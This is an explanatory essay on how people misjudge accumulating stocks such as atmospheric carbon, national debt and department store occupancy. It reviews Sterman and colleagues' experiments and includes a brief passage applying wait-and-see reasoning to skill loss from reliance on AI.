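# Wait-and-See Reasoning About Accumulating Stocks, from Climate Policy to AI Dependence

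## Stocks, flows and the policy of waiting

A wait-and-see policy defers costly action on a problem until harm is evident, in the expectation that people can correct the harm once they see it. People handle much of everyday life this way without trouble. The policy has also had wide support on climate change. *Cloudy skies* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2002) cited a survey in which most Americans accepted that global warming was real. Most also held either that its effects would be gradual, "so we can deal with the problem gradually", or that nobody should take costly steps before the danger was certain.

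John Sterman, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, and Linda Booth Sweeney, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard, suspected that part of the support for wait-and-see climate policy came from a mistake about how quantities accumulate. Their experiments at least confirmed that the mistake was common. Most of the highly educated adults they tested believed that carbon in the air could level off while emissions still exceeded removal. This is impossible by simple arithmetic, since the amount rises whenever more carbon is added than removed.

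### The bathtub

A stock is a quantity that can be measured at a single moment and changes only through what flows in and out. Examples are the water in a bathtub, the carbon dioxide in the air, the money in a bank account and the trained staff of a firm. A flow is the rate at which something fills or drains a stock, so it is measured per unit of time, such as litres per minute, tonnes per year or hires per quarter.

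Suppose the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain lets out 6. The net flow, which is inflow minus outflow, is 4 litres a minute, and after five minutes the tub holds 20 litres more than before. With S for the stock, I for the inflow and O for the outflow, the general rule is:

dS/dt = I − O

The left side is the rate at which the stock changes. At every moment, this rate equals the inflow minus the outflow.

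Now someone turns the tap down from 10 litres a minute to 8. The inflow drops by a fifth and the net flow halves, from 4 to 2, but the water keeps rising, only more slowly. At 6 litres a minute, which equals the outflow, the water stays at whatever level it has reached. It falls only if the tap delivers less than 6. The rule that a stock is constant only when inflow equals outflow is called mass balance, and people who reliably apply it to a bathtub easily get it wrong elsewhere.

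People can easily miss that the US national debt can keep growing while the budget deficit shrinks. The debt is a stock, and the yearly deficit makes up most of its net flow, since the government borrows to cover what its revenue does not. In fiscal 2022 the deficit fell by half, from $2.8 trillion to $1.4 trillion, the Congressional Budget Office (2022) estimated. Over the same twelve months, debt held by the public rose from $22.3 trillion to $24.3 trillion, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Federal Deficit and Debt* (2022). (It grew by more than the deficit because the Treasury also borrows for purposes not counted in the deficit, such as adding to its cash balance.) A smaller deficit still adds to the debt, so reducing the debt generally requires a surplus.

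The debt did fall as a share of GDP that year, from 98.4 to 97.0 percent, because the economy, measured in current prices, grew by a larger percentage than the debt did, as the budget office explained in its *Monthly Budget Review* (2022). Mass balance applies to the debt in dollars, which still rose, and not to the ratio.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in fiscal 2025, when the deficit fell by $41 billion while federal debt and interest payable rose by almost $2 trillion, to $30.3 trillion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Management's Discussion & Analysis* for that year. The deficit then rose to $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The debt rose in all of these years, whether the deficit was rising or falling.

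### Carbon with a fixed rate of removal

For carbon dioxide in the air, the relevant inflow is human emissions. The outflow is net removal, meaning the carbon that oceans and land absorb from the air each year minus what they release. Scientists measure both flows in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon, or GtC, a year and usually give the stock as a concentration in parts per million (ppm). About 2.12 extra GtC in the air raises the concentration by 1 ppm.

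The figures that Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, worked with describe the world of about 2000: emissions of 6.5 GtC a year, removal of roughly half that, and a concentration of about 370 ppm. Suppose that emissions stop growing and stay at 6.5 GtC for good, and that removal stays at 3.25. Each year the air then gains:

6.5 − 3.25 = 3.25 GtC, or about 1.5 ppm

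The annual flows in this calculation, including emissions, stay constant. But after a century the air holds 325 GtC more carbon than at the start, and the CO2 concentration has risen from 370 to about 523 ppm.

Cutting emissions helps, though less than people might expect. If emissions immediately and permanently fell by a quarter, the net flow would halve, but the concentration would still rise to about 447 ppm after a hundred years. Keeping it at 370 ppm would take an immediate cut of half, and lowering it would take a larger cut.

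Fixed removal is a simplification. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2002) explained that plants and the surface of the sea take up carbon dioxide faster as its concentration in the air rises, which slows the rise. They also cited projections that these natural sinks would saturate, which would weaken this effect. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) estimates that in 2025 the ocean took up 3.2 GtC and the land 3.6 GtC, together about double the removal in the example. Emissions had meanwhile grown to 11.7 GtC. The air gained 4.4 GtC, or 2.06 ppm (the estimates leave 0.5 GtC unexplained), and the concentration averaged 425.6 ppm. The example's fixed removal and flat emissions would have given about 408 ppm for that year.

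Removal also varies from year to year. The atmosphere gained 3.6 GtC less in 2025 than in 2024, a record year, even though fossil emissions rose by 1.2 percent. Anyone who judged climate policy by the growth of the stock in those two years would have credited it with an improvement that came mostly from the oceans and land.

The headline for 2026 could lead readers to make the opposite mistake, inferring from a fall in the flow that the stock is falling too. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 percent, according to preliminary data in *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, while the concentration rises by another 2.2 ppm. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a small increase in total emissions, which include land-use change such as deforestation, to 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even if total emissions had fallen by 0.4 percent, the effect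 on the year's rise in concentration would have been too small to notice.

### Stocks that settle by themselves

Many stocks, unlike a tub that drains the same 6 litres a minute at any depth, settle at a particular level because their outflow grows as they fill. Sterman and Booth Sweeney described the heat at the earth's surface this way. Sunlight brings heat in, and the planet radiates more heat back to space as it warms. The surface therefore warms until the outgoing energy matches the incoming energy. Greenhouse gases make it harder for heat to escape, so the surface has to get warmer before the two flows match again.

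In the simplest case the outflow is a constant fraction of the stock, which we can write as S/τ:

dS/dt = I − S/τ

The stock settles at I × τ, where the two terms on the right are equal. The time constant, τ (tau), is the time the stock takes to cover about 63 percent of the distance to its new resting level after its flows change.

Imagine an empty tub with an odd drain, one that lets out a tenth of the water in the tub every minute, under a tap that delivers 10 litres a minute. At first nearly all the water stays. As the tub fills, the drain passes more, and at 100 litres it passes 10 litres a minute and the level stops rising. The time constant here is 10 minutes. After 10 minutes the tub holds about 63 litres, after 20 minutes 86 and after 30 minutes 95. The exact path, for a starting level S₀ and a resting level R, is:

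S(t) = R + (S₀ − R) × e^(−t/τ)

The 63 percent comes from this formula because 1/e of the distance, or about 37 percent, remains after one time constant. The size of the change doesn't affect the timing. If someone doubles the flow from the tap to 20 litres a minute once the tub has settled, the level rises toward 200 litres and covers 63 percent of the new distance in the next 10 minutes.

A stock that settles is safer than one that climbs for ever if its time constant is short, because observers can soon tell where it will settle. If the time constant is long, early readings are misleading. The odd tub has a time constant of 10 minutes, so one minute after the tap opens it has covered less than 10 percent of the distance to its final level, and an observer might judge the effect small. With a time constant of 50 years, someone who checked after five years would likewise find little amiss.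 Correction is just as slow, because the stock takes as long to drain back as it took to fill.

The climate has this kind of lag in addition to the accumulation of carbon. The ocean can absorb a great deal of heat and its layers mix slowly, so the surface would keep warming for a long time even if the concentration of carbon dioxide stayed constant.

### When waiting works

Sterman gives boiling a kettle as an example of a problem that suits a wait-and-see policy. Nobody needs to predict when the water will boil, because the kettle whistles when it does, and whoever hears it can take the kettle off the flame within moments.

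Waiting for the kettle to whistle is safe because the delays are short, but three other conditions also help. The feedback is clear, since the whistle only means that the water is boiling. Chances to correct come often, so a person who reacts too late on Monday can react sooner on Tuesday. And errors waste only some steam and a little gas. Waiting works less well if any of these four conditions is missing. A kettle that whistled half an hour after the boil could boil dry, and people would soon stop getting up for a whistle that also sounded at random.

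The conditions can partly compensate for one another. A long delay does little damage if mistakes are minor, and people can live with the risk of a serious mistake if the warning is early and unmistakable. Waiting is most dangerous when the delay is long and the mistake is hard to undo.

"Delay" covers several lags. In an openDemocracy article, *Why 'wait-and-see' won't do*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney traced the chain from noticing the damage of climate change to ending it, and argued that waiting works only if the delay at every link is short. The same chain applies to other slow harms, with different entries in the last column.

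| Link where delay can arise | Kettle | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| From the first harm to its detection | The whistle sounds at once | Noisy weather hides the trend, and causes are hard to pin down |
| From detection to a decision | One person decides | Governments have to negotiate and legislate |
| From the decision to a change in the flow | A hand lifts the kettle | Countries have to replace power stations, vehicles and buildings |
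| From the flow to the stock | Heating stops in seconds | Carbon in the air rises until emissions fall to the rate of removal |
| From the stock to the end of the harm | The steam stops | Warming continues for a time, and ice goes on melting |

These delays add up, and the stock keeps growing through most of them. In the fixed-removal example, suppose people recognise serious harm at 450 ppm, take ten years to agree on a response, and then need another twenty to bring emissions steadily down from 6.5 GtC a year to the 3.25 that natural processes remove. The concentration rises by about 15 ppm during the ten years of talks and by another 15 during the twenty years of cuts. It levels off near 481 ppm and returns to 450 only if emissions fall further. Thirty years is a fairly optimistic estimate for rebuilding the world's energy supply.

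Supporters of waiting often point out that the size of the harm is uncertain. Sterman and Booth Sweeney replied in the openDemocracy article that uncertainty is why people buy insurance and keep smoke detectors, since nobody can insure a house after it has burned down. The comparison is fair where a remedy would come too late to help and the premium is small compared with the possible loss. It doesn't show how large a premium is worth paying. Waiting can also have value because it keeps a choice open until people know more, which economists call option value.

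Gradual harms from AI raise the same problem, but much less is known about the flows. People who hand tasks to AI systems may lose unaided skill, which is how well they perform those tasks without AI. An organisation that stops training beginners may lose institutional capacity, which is its ability to do a task with its own people, routines and records. Both look like stocks, at least at first sight, because practice and hiring fill them while forgetting and retirement drain them. Reliance, the share of the work that people do with AI, could grow for years while the output stays as good as ever, in which case people would have no warning of the loss.

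A manager who plans to deal with such losses when they show up is following a wait-and-see policy, even if nobody calls it that. That policy would be sensible for a kettle. Whether it is sensible for a loss of skill or capacity depends on whether anyone would notice the loss in time, how long rebuilding would take, how many attempts the organisation would get, and how much harm a late response would do.

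## The experiments on emissions and atmospheric carbon

Sterman and Booth Sweeney first tested how people reason about the carbon stock by giving two short written tasks to students at MIT and the University of Chicago between 1999 and 2002. Each task explained global warming in a few sentences, showed past changes in emissions and temperature, and described an imaginary future. The students had to say how the climate would respond, which took no more than simple arithmetic.

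The MIT students were about 29 years old on average, and most were studying business. Two thirds had first degrees in engineering, computer science, mathematics or the sciences, and more than a third already held a graduate degree. All of them could certainly do the subtraction that the task required.

### When emissions stop overnight

In one task, students imagined that human emissions of carbon dioxide fell to zero in 2000 and stayed there, then sketched the amount in the air, the temperature, or both, for the next 50 years. Oceans and plants would go on taking up carbon after the human inflow stopped, so the amount in the air should peak at once and then slowly decline. Only 22 percent of 97 MIT students and 36 percent of 44 Chicago students drew this. Another 31 percent at MIT drew a line that levelled off and never fell, which would be right only if natural uptake and natural release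 cancelled exactly. The researchers thought it more likely that these students had ignored the natural flows.

The researchers based their marking of the temperature sketches on a simulation with Fiddaman's (1997) climate-economy model, in which the surface warmed for about three more decades after emissions stopped and then cooled very slowly. They accepted sketches in which temperature kept rising, peaked at any time after 2000 and then fell. By this standard, 36 percent of 186 MIT students and 21 percent of 102 Chicago students were right. Another 18 percent of the MIT students drew a temperature that levelled off and stayed there, which the researchers marked as wrong. Newer climate research has made that decision doubtful, as the comparison below shows.

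The researchers had expected students to do better on temperature if they also sketched the carbon stock. But at MIT, only 28 percent of those who drew both curves got temperature right, compared with 46 percent of those who drew only temperature. Students with a weak grasp of accumulation had probably copied the shape of one curve into the other, since 76 percent gave carbon dioxide and temperature the same pattern. This copying resembles the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern over time as its flows.

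### Why 400 and 340 ppm

Nobody expects emissions to stop overnight, so mistakes about that scenario may be excusable. Sterman and Booth Sweeney therefore wrote a more realistic task, which MIT students did on the first day of a course in spring 2002. They condensed the task description from a nontechnical summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel. The description stated explicitly that natural processes removed about half as much carbon dioxide as people emitted.

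Each student then saw a graph in which the concentration moved gradually from about 370 ppm to a new level and stayed there from 2100. For 85 students it rose to 400 ppm, and for 86 it fell to 340 ppm, a change of about 8 percent in each case. The students chose, from seven options, the path that human emissions would have to take to produce that concentration.

The rise to 400 ppm helps distinguish students who match patterns from those who reason about accumulation. A student who matches patterns sees atmospheric carbon climb and level off, and picks emissions that do the same. A student who thinks of the atmosphere as a bathtub notices that it is already filling fast and must fill more and more slowly until it stops, so emissions must fall. In the 340 ppm case, both ways of thinking point to lower emissions, so a pattern matcher can get the right answer by luck.

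A rise of 30 ppm means about 64 GtC more carbon in the air. With emissions at 6.5 GtC a year and removal at 3.25, the air would gain that much in about 20 years. To limit the rise to 30 ppm with constant removal, emissions falling in a straight line would have to reach 3.25 GtC a year within about 39 years. If emissions fell by only 8 percent and then stayed level, the concentration would reach nearly 500 ppm after a century. The researchers were lenient here too, accepting any gradual fall of more than 8 percent. For the concentration to start falling toward 340 ppm, emissions would have to drop below removal immediately, which means a cut of more than half.

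| Path of emissions chosen | Rise to 400 ppm (85 students) | Fall to 340 ppm (86 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rising through 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Rise by about 8%, then level off | 21% | 0% |
| Rise by less than 8%, then level off | 20% | 2% |
| Stay at the current rate | 14% | 7% |
| Fall gradually by about 8% | 7% | 23% |
| Fall gradually by more than 8% | 18% (correct) | 22% |
| Drop at once by more than 8% | 14% | 44% (correct) |

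In the 400 ppm case, 61 percent of participants let emissions rise or stay level. The 14 percent who chose an immediate drop arguably deserved some credit for seeing that emissions had to fall a long way, but counting them would only raise the score from 18 to 32 percent. In the 340 ppm case, about 90 percent chose some kind of fall. Nearly a quarter chose a gradual fall of 8 percent, which copied the concentration curve exactly and would have let the concentration keep rising.

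The students also chose a path for temperature. In the 400 ppm case, 69 percent of 84 students correctly expected warming to continue, but they could have reached that answer by copying the rising concentration curve. In the 340 ppm case, the answer the researchers wanted was again continued warming, and only 23 percent of 85 students gave it. Most of the others expected temperature to fall, and 61 percent expected it to end up below its current level.

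Some students explained their choices by the shapes of the graphs. One wrote that "all of the graphs seem to have the same shape" and concluded that the reaction should follow the action. Another expected emissions, concentration and temperature to show the same tendency with a small time gap. A few understood the task and wrote that a stable concentration requires emissions and removal to balance. Others used the right terms but still reasoned incorrectly. One thought that if emissions rose a little and then stabilised, plants and algae would adapt to the new equilibrium and the concentration would fall.

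### What the first tasks left open

That student's answer shows a weakness in the multiple-choice task. Someone who believes that plants will absorb far more carbon in future can let emissions rise without contradicting themselves. For the concentration to hold steady while emissions rise by 8 percent, removal would have to more than double, to about 7 GtC a year. Someone who expects this is wrong about plants but may understand accumulation. The students didn't have to state their assumptions about removal, so it is impossible to tell from their answers which mistake they made.

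Sterman and Booth Sweeney neither paid nor graded the students who did the zero-emissions task, and gave them about ten minutes, so weak incentives or too little time might explain the poor results. They pointed out that research on incentives shows mixed effects, and that most people judge climate news under similar time pressure. They also suspected that people would do worse with ordinary media reports, which rarely mention removal. These replies are reasonable, but the researchers left the effects of time and incentives to future work.

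They were more confident in rejecting the complaint that graphs and written scenarios are an unnatural way to test people. Filling a real bathtub takes no understanding of flows, since one can watch the water and turn off the tap. But people mostly follow the climate, a company's order book or an epidemic through graphs, tables and text, so a test on paper is quite close to the real situation.

### The 2007 study

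The 2007 study of public complacency fixed the problem of hidden assumptions about removal. It collected 212 usable responses from MIT students, who again read a text drawn from an IPCC summary and saw the concentration move to either 400 or 340 ppm. This time, some students chose from written answers, some sketched the path of emissions, and some sketched both emissions and net removal.

The students who sketched both flows drew their estimate of removal first, then drew emissions on the same axes. Any estimate of removal was acceptable as long as the two lines fitted the concentration curve. For a rise to 400 ppm, emissions must exceed removal during the rise and equal it once the concentration levels off. For a fall to 340 ppm, emissions must stay below removal and then equal it. Checking the lines against each other requires no climate science, so the format isolates stock-flow failure,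 meaning a wrong inference about a stock from information about its flows.

Of the students who drew both flows, 84 percent violated mass balance, 63 percent by showing emissions still above removal while the concentration was stable and 21 percent in some other way.

Across all three formats, 58 percent thought that emissions could rise or stay level while carbon dioxide stabilised at 400 ppm. This is close to the 61 percent in the 2002 task but weaker evidence than the 63 percent, because it may include students who expected removal to grow enormously. The students who drew both flows showed what they assumed about removal, and most of them drew an emissions line that was inconsistent with that assumption.

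The researchers also coded 198 written explanations. These are useful, but people often come up with reasons after choosing an answer, so a student who wrote about balance may still have copied the curve.

The error doesn't depend on seeing a rising concentration curve and drawing a similar one out of habit. When the researchers gave 68 executives a version without graphs, 96 percent violated mass balance. This rate was higher than the students', but that doesn't mean removing the graphs made things worse, because the executives also differed from the students in age, experience and probably how recently they had studied anything technical.

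All of these samples came from an educated elite, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. The classroom conditions may also have affected them. The results do show that good technical training gives little protection against the reasoning error. The samples also suit the researchers' argument, since people like these often go on to run companies and ministries.

### The article in *Science*

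*Risk Communication on Climate* (Sterman, 2008), published in *Science*, brought the result to a much larger audience. It describes the 212 students and then reports that 84 percent violated the principles of accumulation. That figure applies only to the students who drew both flows, but a reader could easily take it as 84 percent of all 212. The misreading matters little for the conclusion, but people who quote the study should use the correct denominator.

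Three fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most of the others had trained in economics. In the typical wrong answer Sterman published, emissions followed the shape of the concentration curve and ended up well above removal.

He thought people who favour waiting treat the climate as a simple system that responds quickly, when it has long delays, feedbacks and possible abrupt changes. He wanted the IPCC to write its findings in plain language and suggested teaching with bathtub analogies and interactive simulators. He rejected a secret technical programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, arguing that billions of people would have to change what they buy and vote for.

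The experiments measured whether people could infer a stock from its flows, but not whether those who got it wrong were more willing to wait.

### Constant concentration and zero emissions

Climate scientists have since changed their account of what happens to temperature after emissions stop. This affects some of the marking in the 2002 tasks and one argument the researchers based on them. Two cases are easy to confuse.

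In one case, people emit carbon dioxide exactly as fast as oceans and land remove it, so the concentration stays constant. The surface keeps warming for a long time, as the deep ocean slowly warms and takes up less heat from the surface.

In the other case, emissions stop. Oceans and land continue to absorb carbon, so the concentration falls and the greenhouse effect weakens. The ocean also takes up less and less heat, as in the constant case, which by itself would warm the surface. These two effects roughly cancel, so temperature stays about level.

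*Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (Matthews and Solomon, 2013) warned that many people had misread the constant-concentration case as showing that much future warming was inevitable whatever happened to emissions. It argued that further warming from carbon dioxide depends on further emissions. On this view, the inertia that matters most is in the power stations, vehicles and buildings that keep emitting.

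*Is There Warming in the Pipeline?* (MacDougall and colleagues, 2020) compared 18 climate models. In the main experiment, emissions stopped after 1,000 GtC. Fifty years later, the average temperature across the models was 0.07°C lower than when emissions stopped. Individual models ranged from 0.36°C cooler to 0.29°C warmer, and some kept warming for much longer. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and Climate Stabilization* (Palazzo Corner and colleagues, 2023) reported that the IPCC's best estimate is also no change, with substantial uncertainty. Temperatures are therefore most likely to stay roughly level after emissions stop, but they could still rise or fall.

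### Marking the answers again

By this newer standard, the students who drew a level temperature after emissions stopped came closest to the best estimate, although the researchers had marked them wrong.

| Temperature after emissions stop | MIT (186 students) | Chicago (102 students) | Marking in 2002 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises for decades, then falls slowly | 36% | 21% | Correct | Possible, but warmer than the best estimate |
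| Levels off and never falls | 18% | 19% | Wrong | Closest to the best estimate |
| Peaks at once, then falls | 22% | 29% | Wrong | Possible if the fall is slight |
| Keeps rising | 11% | 20% | Wrong | Possible in some models |

If only a level temperature counts as right, the MIT score falls from 36 to 18 percent. If either of the first two answers counts, it rises to 54 percent. The temperature question is no longer a good test, because the true path depends on two large effects that nearly cancel, and people can't work out the sizes of those effects just by reasoning about stocks and flows.

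The new marking also reverses the odd result about sketching the carbon stock. Among the MIT students who drew both curves, 25 percent had temperature level off for good, compared with 9 percent of those who drew only temperature. Drawing the stock now appears to have helped, but some students probably reached the right temperature curve by copying a wrong carbon dioxide curve, without understanding why the temperature levels off. Many had wrongly drawn carbon dioxide as a level line, and most gave temperature the same shape as carbon dioxide.

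The researchers' assessment of the temperature answers for the 340 ppm scenario is also questionable. They reasoned that warming would most likely continue, because 340 ppm is still far above the preindustrial 280 ppm. But the surface had already warmed in response to the carbon in the air, and a falling concentration would offset much of the warming still to come. In their own zero-emissions simulation, the concentration returned to its 1990 level of around 354 ppm after 50 years. A fall to 340 ppm by 2100 is fairly similar, so temperature might well have stayed near its level in 2000. None of the 85 students chose this option. The 23 percent who chose continued warming may have been no more right than many of the others.

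None of this affects the answers about carbon. Carbon dioxide does fall after emissions stop, as the marking scheme assumed, and a stable concentration still requires emissions to equal removal, however temperature changes. Discoveries about the ocean can't change the 84 and 63 percent figures in the 2007 study, because they come from comparing the two lines each student drew.

### What happens to the argument against waiting

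Sterman and Booth Sweeney argued in 2002 that people must act decades before they can know the consequences, partly because temperature would keep rising long after emissions fell. That reason is now weaker, because if carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the warming from them would probably stop within a few years or decades. The long delays come earlier, while governments negotiate and countries replace the machinery that burns fuel.

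Waiting also looks worse because, in the newer average, temperature stays about the same after emissions stop. In the simulation that the researchers used, it eventually began to fall, though slowly. A society that waited until warming was clearly harmful would be left with about the same harmful temperature for a very long time, even if it could then stop emitting at once.

The newer results also imply a larger cut in emissions. MIT News's account of the study mentioned only the drop of at least half that would stabilise the concentration. That is right as a first step, but the surface would keep warming. Stopping the warming requires emissions to fall to roughly zero, net of any carbon people deliberately remove.

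Temperature therefore behaves much like a stock with emissions as its inflow and almost no outflow. The planet keeps warming as long as people emit carbon dioxide, and its temperature stays about the same once they stop. This relationship may be easier to explain than the original task, since nobody has to estimate what the oceans and forests will do. It also makes pattern matching more misleading than it was in that task, because temperature keeps rising even after a large fall in emissions.

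### The flows and the stock in 2026

Something close to the experiment has since happened in the real world. Total emissions grew by only 0.3 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, compared with 1.7 percent a year in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The atmospheric concentration still rose. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) recorded 422.8 ppm for 2024, and the Global Carbon Project puts it at 427.7 ppm for 2026. Someone who assumed that concentration follows the same pattern as emissions would have expected it to nearly level off. The 2026 figure is 54 percent above the preindustrial level and far above the 400 ppm that the students had imagined for 2100.

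Total emissions in 2026 would reach a record of about 11.8 GtC. This comprises 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement and 5.1 billion from changes in land use. Carbon Brief's range for fossil emissions runs from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so the direction is uncertain. Oil accounts for most of the expected fall, because the conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies. Land-use emissions are rising, mainly because of peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia during a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

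Oceans and land still remove about half of what people emit. Over the past decade the ocean took up 27 percent and the land 22 percent, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency. Emissions would have to fall by 51 percent to match that decade's average removal. In 2025, when the land took up more than in any year on record, a cut of about 42 percent would have been enough. The rule of thumb from the experiments is therefore still fairly accurate after 25 years, although both flows are now much larger.

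The projections of declining removal that Sterman and Booth Sweeney cited have been less accurate so far, since removal had roughly doubled by 2025. Removal grew in large part because the concentration rose by more than 50 ppm over the same period. In the 400 ppm scenario, the concentration would have risen by only 30 ppm over a whole century, so the observed doubling gives little support to a student who expected removal to double in that scenario.

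The researchers were right, though, that warming would weaken the sinks. According to research described in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025), the sinks were about 15 percent weaker over the past decade than they would have been without climate change, and their decline caused about 8 percent of the rise in concentration since 1960. The current El Niño will probably weaken the land sink in 2027, in which case the concentration could rise faster even if emissions did not.

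People could also try to enlarge the outflow. New forests already absorb a lot of carbon dioxide, but deforestation releases more. Each year, newer removal methods offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. For now, people can control little besides the inflow.

Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so scientists can estimate how much more people can emit before the planet reaches a given temperature. CSIRO puts this remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. At the 2026 emission rate, these budgets would last about 3.5, 12 and 24 years.

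If emissions fell in a straight line to zero starting now, each budget would last twice as long as it would at today's emissions. For 1.7°C, countries would have about 24 years to complete the decline. If they first kept emissions level for five years, they would have less than 14, because each year of waiting takes two years off the time left for the cuts.

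## Why educated people misjudge accumulation

Carbon is an awkward subject for testing how people reason about stocks, because participants bring beliefs about forests, oceans and politics. Researchers have therefore set the same kind of problem about bathtubs, bank accounts and shops, which require no background knowledge, and well-educated people often get those wrong too.

In *Bathtub dynamics* (2000), Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave MIT graduate students a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, then asked them to sketch how much water the tub held over time. *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* (Cronin and Gonzalez, 2007) reports that only 36 percent drew it correctly. Many of the wrong sketches repeated the shape of the flows. This rule of thumb, called the correlation heuristic, also led students in the carbon tasks to match emissions to the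 concentration curve.

### Why the shortcut often works

*Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) explains that sensible people use the heuristic because causes and effects often do go together. People who eat certain mushrooms fall ill, and rustling leaves can mean that a predator is near. School may strengthen the habit, because children practise proportions a lot, such as working out how many cups of water fill three buckets if two cups fill one.

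The heuristic even works for a stock if the net flow grows exponentially, meaning by the same percentage every year. Take a net flow that starts at N₀ and grows at the rate g:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt)

Adding up everything that has flowed in since the start gives the stock:

S(t) = S₀ + (N₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Eventually the exponential term is much larger than the constants, and the stock is close to N(t)/g, the net flow divided by its growth rate. The stock and the net flow then grow at the same percentage rate, so their graphs have the same shape, which happens only with exponential curves.

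Suppose a woman has 20,000 euros in an account that pays no interest. She deposits 1,000 euros the first year and raises the deposit by 5 percent each year. After about 14 years, her yearly deposit has doubled to 2,000 euros and her balance has doubled to 40,000. She then starts cutting the deposit by 5 percent a year. After another 14 years, she is back to depositing 1,000 euros a year, but her balance has grown to about 60,000.

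Economies, government deficits and greenhouse gas emissions have all had strong exponential trends. Between 1950 and 2005, the US deficit and the national debt had a correlation of 0.80, so anyone who expected the debt to follow the deficit would have been right much of the time. This heuristic becomes unreliable once the flow stops growing exponentially, which is also when people trying to control the stock most need the right answer.

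### The department store

Sterman published the best-known test in 2002. Participants see a graph with two jagged lines showing how many people enter and leave a department store each minute for 30 minutes. They have to name the minutes when the most people entered, when the most people left, and when the store held the most and the fewest people. They can also tick "can't be determined".

Cronin and colleagues later used a shorter version, which fits in a table. Participants saw only the numbers entering and leaving. The last two rows show the calculation.

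| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Net flow | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| Change since the start | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

The number of people in the store rises through minute 6 because more people enter than leave. In minute 7 equal numbers enter and leave, and from minute 8 more people leave than enter. The store is therefore fullest at the end of minutes 6 and 7.

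Because the number of people in the store rises and then falls, the store must be emptiest at either the start or the end. It gains 12 people before the turning point and loses 24 afterwards, so it is emptiest at the end, with 12 fewer people than at the start, however many were there to begin with.

The original graph works the same way. The lines cross at minute 13, and the area between them after the crossing is twice the area before it. A solver can see without calculating that the store is fullest at minute 13 and emptiest at minute 30. To check that the areas were easy to compare, the researchers asked 12 members of MIT's support staff which was larger, and all 12 picked the right one.

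Cronin and colleagues gave the original task to 173 graduate students, nearly all from MIT. All had taken calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95 percent found the peaks of the two flows, but only 44 percent worked out when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest.

Asked when the store was fullest, about 29 percent of people chose minute 8, when the net inflow was greatest. This was the most common mistake on that question. Asked when the store was emptiest, 30 percent chose minute 17, when the net outflow was greatest. The equivalent mistake in the short version is to choose minute 2, when the store gains five people, more than in any other minute, but is still filling four minutes later.

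Another 17 percent thought it was impossible to tell when the store was fullest, and 25 percent thought the same about when it was emptiest. These students hadn't matched any pattern. Some may have believed they needed to know how many people were in the store at the start, which isn't on the graph.

### Simpler explanations

The original graph contains 60 numbers, which might be too many to keep in mind. The 12-minute version has 24. A later MIT class did slightly better on the shorter version, at 52 and 41 percent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Cronin and Gonzalez had already tried very simple graphs with only five points. About 36 percent of the participants who saw these found the fullest minute, no better than those who saw 21 points.

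Cronin and colleagues tested whether people misjudge accumulation because they read graphs badly. They randomly gave students in the MIT class the 12-minute data as a line graph, a bar chart, a table or a paragraph of text.

| Display | Found when the store was fullest | Found when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph (63 students) | 52% | 41% |
| Bar chart (64) | 69% | 55% |
| Table (78) | 54% | 45% |
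| Text (59) | 47% | 42% |

Students without a graph did no better, so difficulty with graphs can't be the main cause. The bar chart's advantage of 17 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, so the researchers gave it little weight. But the difference is large, and with about 64 students in each group, the experiment was too small to settle whether it was real.

The display had a clearer effect on the kind of mistake students made. Among those who misidentified the fullest minute, 44 percent of students with a line graph chose the minute with the greatest net inflow, compared with 16 percent with a bar chart, 6 percent with text and 3 percent with a table. When the display had no visible peak, students rarely used the correlation heuristic, but about as many answered wrongly. People seem to fall back on the heuristic when they don't know how to proceed, so it is probably not the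 main cause of their errors.

People may also fail because the setting is unfamiliar, since few think about how full a shop is. Cronin and colleagues rewrote the task for 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some read about a bathtub, some about a shop, and some about two cars, where the stock is the distance between them. When asked when the stock was greatest, 23 percent answered correctly for the bathtub, 22 percent for the shop and 38 percent for the cars. Each group had only 13 to 18 people, so these results are very weak evidence. Cronin and Gonzalez ran a better test, in which 81 students read about either a shop or a current account. Between 32 and 43 percent of each group answered the same question correctly, so a familiar setting probably doesn't help much.

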